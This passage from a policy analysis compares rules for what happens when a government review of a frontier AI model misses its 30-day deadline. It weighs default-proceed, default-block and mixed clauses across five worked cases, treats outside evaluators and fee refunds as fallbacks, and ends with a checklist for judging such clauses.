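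A second option is to continue the hold only if someone has filed a concern. This releases models nobody has raised concerns about, but it rewards an office for not reviewing them, since testers can't find problems in a file they haven't opened. The continued hold also needs an end date. Anthropic's framework suggests one for emergency orders, which an agency could issue immediately but which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them.

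The law could also allow hosted access after a missed deadline while still blocking the release of open weights. Drug law similarly distinguishes monitored trials from general sale. The distinction wouldn't be new to Congress, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives already treats publishing an existing model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new public report. But developers who publish the weights of all their models would bear nearly all of the delay. They include some of the smaller companies and academic groups that compete with the largest labs, and they may have the stronger free-speech claim.

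Automatic referral would send a model whose review is overdue to a named senior official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, who would have perhaps five days to decide. English planning applicants can similarly appeal to a minister. But senior officials are more exposed than junior ones to the political pressure that Cato fears, and they can't test a model themselves. The statute would still have to cover what happens if the senior official also misses the deadline.

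### Outside evaluators as substitutes

Someone outside the agency could finish a late review, as some American states allow for building projects. A 2023 Texas law lets a qualified outsider, such as a licensed engineer, do the review if a local authority is more than 15 days late in deciding on a plan or permit. The applicant may not review its own plans.

The engineer can compare the plans with a published building code, but evaluators of frontier models have no standard as settled as that. Khan notes that nobody has agreed on how to measure some of the main risks, including loss of control. An outside evaluator who started on day 31 would need time to learn how the model works. It would be quicker to appoint one on the day of submission and give it the same access as the government's testers, though the developer would then pay for a second review that it usually didn't need.

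The FRONTIER Act would create a supply of such evaluators. The government would license them after checking that they were independent of the AI industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so its main risk would be losing the licence.

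Under the bill, these evaluators would assess a developer's safety practices at least every six months. The first engagement could begin as late as a year after the government had licensed an evaluator able to take the work. The bill doesn't use the evaluators to replace a late agency's review, so a drafter who wanted them to handle overdue models would have to add a duty to judge a specific model by a fixed date.

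The developer would also choose its evaluator, which would give evaluators a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework proposes that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. This would work better than letting the developer choose after the deadline, when it would probably pick whoever promised the fastest approval.

Khan doubts that a private system is needed, because the federal government uses private assessors for cloud services only when there are too many to check itself, and there are only about five frontier labs. This is a fair objection to making private evaluators the main reviewers. It is less persuasive against using them as a fallback, which would matter only when the government had already failed to keep up. The bigger problem is finding enough evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026),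 a November report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that even California needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

Congress can't give private companies unlimited public power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set working conditions for other producers. The comparison is loose because an independent evaluator doesn't compete with the developer, but the statute would be legally safer if the agency could overrule an evaluator within a few days.

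### Refunding the fee

Some governments reduce or refund fees when they miss a deadline. In Florida, local governments must cut the fee for many building permits by 10% for each business day they are late. In England, councils must refund the fee for a major planning application if they haven't decided it after 26 weeks, unless the applicant has agreed to wait longer. Councils can therefore avoid the refund by asking for more time, and an applicant who wants permission has good reason to agree.

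For frontier AI, a refund would hardly compensate the developer. If the fee were $1 million, Florida's formula would return $100,000 a day, while the earlier break-even test assumed that a delay costs society $5 million a day. Yet the same refund could ruin the office. If it reviewed ten models a year and finished every review two weeks late, it would lose all $10 million of its fees and have even fewer testers. The refund should therefore come from the budget of the whole Commerce Department, whose leaders can move staff to the office. A refund can press those leaders to prevent delays under any lapse rule, but it doesn't settle whether the developer may release the model.

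### Three draft clauses

These clauses use the June order's 30-day period because federal officials and developers already work with it. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, thought that even the 30-day version laid the groundwork for licensing.

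The first clause is pure default-proceed:

> The developer may release the model when the reviewer approves it or 30 days after submitting it, whichever comes first, unless the reviewer has refused approval in writing.

The second is pure default-block:

> The developer may not release the model until the reviewer approves it in writing. The reviewer must decide within 30 days.

The third is a mixed rule:

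> (a) The developer may not release the model until the reviewer approves it or 30 days have passed since submission. If the reviewer refuses the model in writing within that time, the developer may not release it. (b) The reviewer may extend the 30 days once, by 15 days, by publishing a signed finding that names a specific danger and the tests still needed. (c) Days on which the reviewer is closed for lack of funding do not count toward these periods. (d) If the period ends without a decision, the developer may offer the model only through servers where the developer can switch it off, and may not publish the weights until the reviewer approves.

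### Five cases

In each case the developer submits its model on 1 March, so day 30 is 31 March. The model turns out to be safe, and the reviewer approves it as soon as the review is finished.

1. The office is short of staff and would finish on day 50. It has found nothing worrying.
2. A tester files a concern on day 28, and the tests that settle it finish on day 40.
3. The government shuts down for 43 days after day 10. The office needs 20 more days of work when it reopens.
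4. The developer sends a repaired checkpoint on day 25 and wants to release that version. Checking it takes ten days.
5. The developer plans to publish open weights. The office is late, as in the first case.

| Case | Pure proceed | Pure block | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Late, no concern | 31 March | 20 April | 31 March, hosted only |
| 2. Concern on day 28 | 31 March | 10 April | 10 April, after an extension |
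| 3. Shutdown | 31 March | 13 May | 13 May |
| 4. New checkpoint | 31 March if it counts as the same model, otherwise 5 April | 5 April | 31 March if it counts as the same model, otherwise 5 April |
| 5. Open weights | 31 March | 20 April | 20 April |

The dates under pure block are only forecasts. If the short-staffed office took until August, the developer would have to wait until August. Under the other two clauses, a developer with a hosted model can work out its latest release date in advance, except that it can't predict how long a shutdown would last.

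### Where pure proceed and pure block go wrong

Pure proceed works worst in the open-weights case. The developer publishes the weights 20 days before the office finishes its review, and if the office then finds a serious danger, nobody can recall the weights. The only fix is a separate rule for open weights, which makes the clause a mixed rule.

The shutdown case is almost as bad, because the public gets a model that officials examined for only ten days. Adding paragraph (c) of the mixed rule would stop the clock on day 10 and restart it on day 53, moving the deadline from day 30 to day 73, or 13 May. At $5 million a day, that 43-day delay would cost society $215 million for each model held.

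When a tester has filed a concern, under pure proceed the reviewer must decide on day 30 whether to refuse a model that may be safe or let through one that may be dangerous. A cautious official would probably refuse, so the actual release could easily come later than 10 April. A 15-day extension avoids forcing that choice on day 30 and costs at most $75 million. Suppose a filed concern raises the chance of serious danger from 2% to 20%. With the other values in the break-even test unchanged, the extension is worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than about $1.1 billion of harm. Without a filed concern, the threshold would be about $10.7 billion.

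Pure block does best on open weights, but it treats a hosted model that raises no concerns the same way. In the first case, the developer waits 20 extra days because the office is short of staff, which costs it $100 million. Its only way to challenge the delay is a lawsuit like Barr's. The clause would also probably fail in court if a release counted as speech.

If the overdue model went to a second official on day 31, and that official had 15 days to decide, the decision would come by 15 April. That would save only five days in this example, but months if the first office took until August.

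### Repairing the mixed rule

The mixed rule has fewer bad results, but it isn't ready to enact as written.

In the first case, the clause treats "no concern" the same whether the office ran every important test and was finishing its report or ran none of them. One fix is to limit access to vetted customers for the first 15 days unless the office has completed a short list of essential tests. If restricted access cuts the cost of delay to $2 million a day, as in the earlier sandbox example, the limit would cost about $30 million. It would also give the developer a reason to help the office finish those tests early.

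In the second case, if the office also misses the extended deadline, the developer could offer the model to the public on 15 April even though a signed government finding of a specific danger is still unresolved. The 14-day court extension described earlier would give the office until 29 April, at a cost of up to $70 million.

A long shutdown makes the mixed rule harsh on developers. Adding the earlier 30-day limit on pauses would give vetted customers access from 10 April while public release waited until 13 May. That would save about $99 million if restricted access reduced the daily cost from $5 million to $2 million. But officials would have examined the model for only ten days before those customers started using it, so the developer should have to log their use and report serious problems.

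The checkpoint case shows that none of the three clauses defines "the model". Adding the earlier rule, which ties permission to one exact version and gives repairs a shorter review, would fix this, with a five-day delay in this case.

For open weights, paragraph (d) has the same weakness as pure block, because the office could keep the weights unpublished for years by not ruling. The statute could transfer the decision to a licensed evaluator on day 60 and require a ruling by day 90, or 30 May. That would cost one evaluator's fee and require someone to have followed the review from the start. If the evaluator was also late, the developer would need a quick route to court. Releasing the weights automatically at that point would bring back the problem that paragraph (d) was meant to prevent.

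With these repairs, the mixed rule would run to a page or two. The pure proceed and pure block rules are shorter and easier to read, but courts and officials would have to settle the same questions later, probably while a model's release is pending.

### A checklist for judging someone else's clause

A defunct bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), shows why the details need checking. It gave officials 90 days to review a model, starting when an official accepted the developer's notice rather than when the notice arrived. The official could prohibit release by notifying the developer within five days of completing the review, so a late review could also push back the deadline for prohibiting release.

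These questions should expose most problems of this kind:

1. Does the ban on release end on a date, or only when an official does something?
2. Who controls the start of the clock? Look for words such as "accepted" or "complete".
3. What can stop, restart or extend the clock, and can the two sides agree to it privately?
4. Which outcomes count as a decision, and where and by when must the reviewer publish it?
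5. What must a refusal contain? If an official can refuse without naming a failed test or a missing document, the deadline offers little protection.
6. What happens in a shutdown, after a tied vote, or when the post of the person who signs is empty?
7. Does silence cover one exact version, and does it cover open weights?
8. After a silent release, who can stop the model, on what grounds and how quickly?
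9. Does an express approval bring benefits that silence doesn't? If so, developers will probably give up the deadline to get them.
10. If the developer and the reviewer both prefer delay, can anyone else enforce the deadline?
11. What release date does the clause give in each of the five cases? Ask two lawyers to work it out separately, and rewrite the clause wherever their dates differ.
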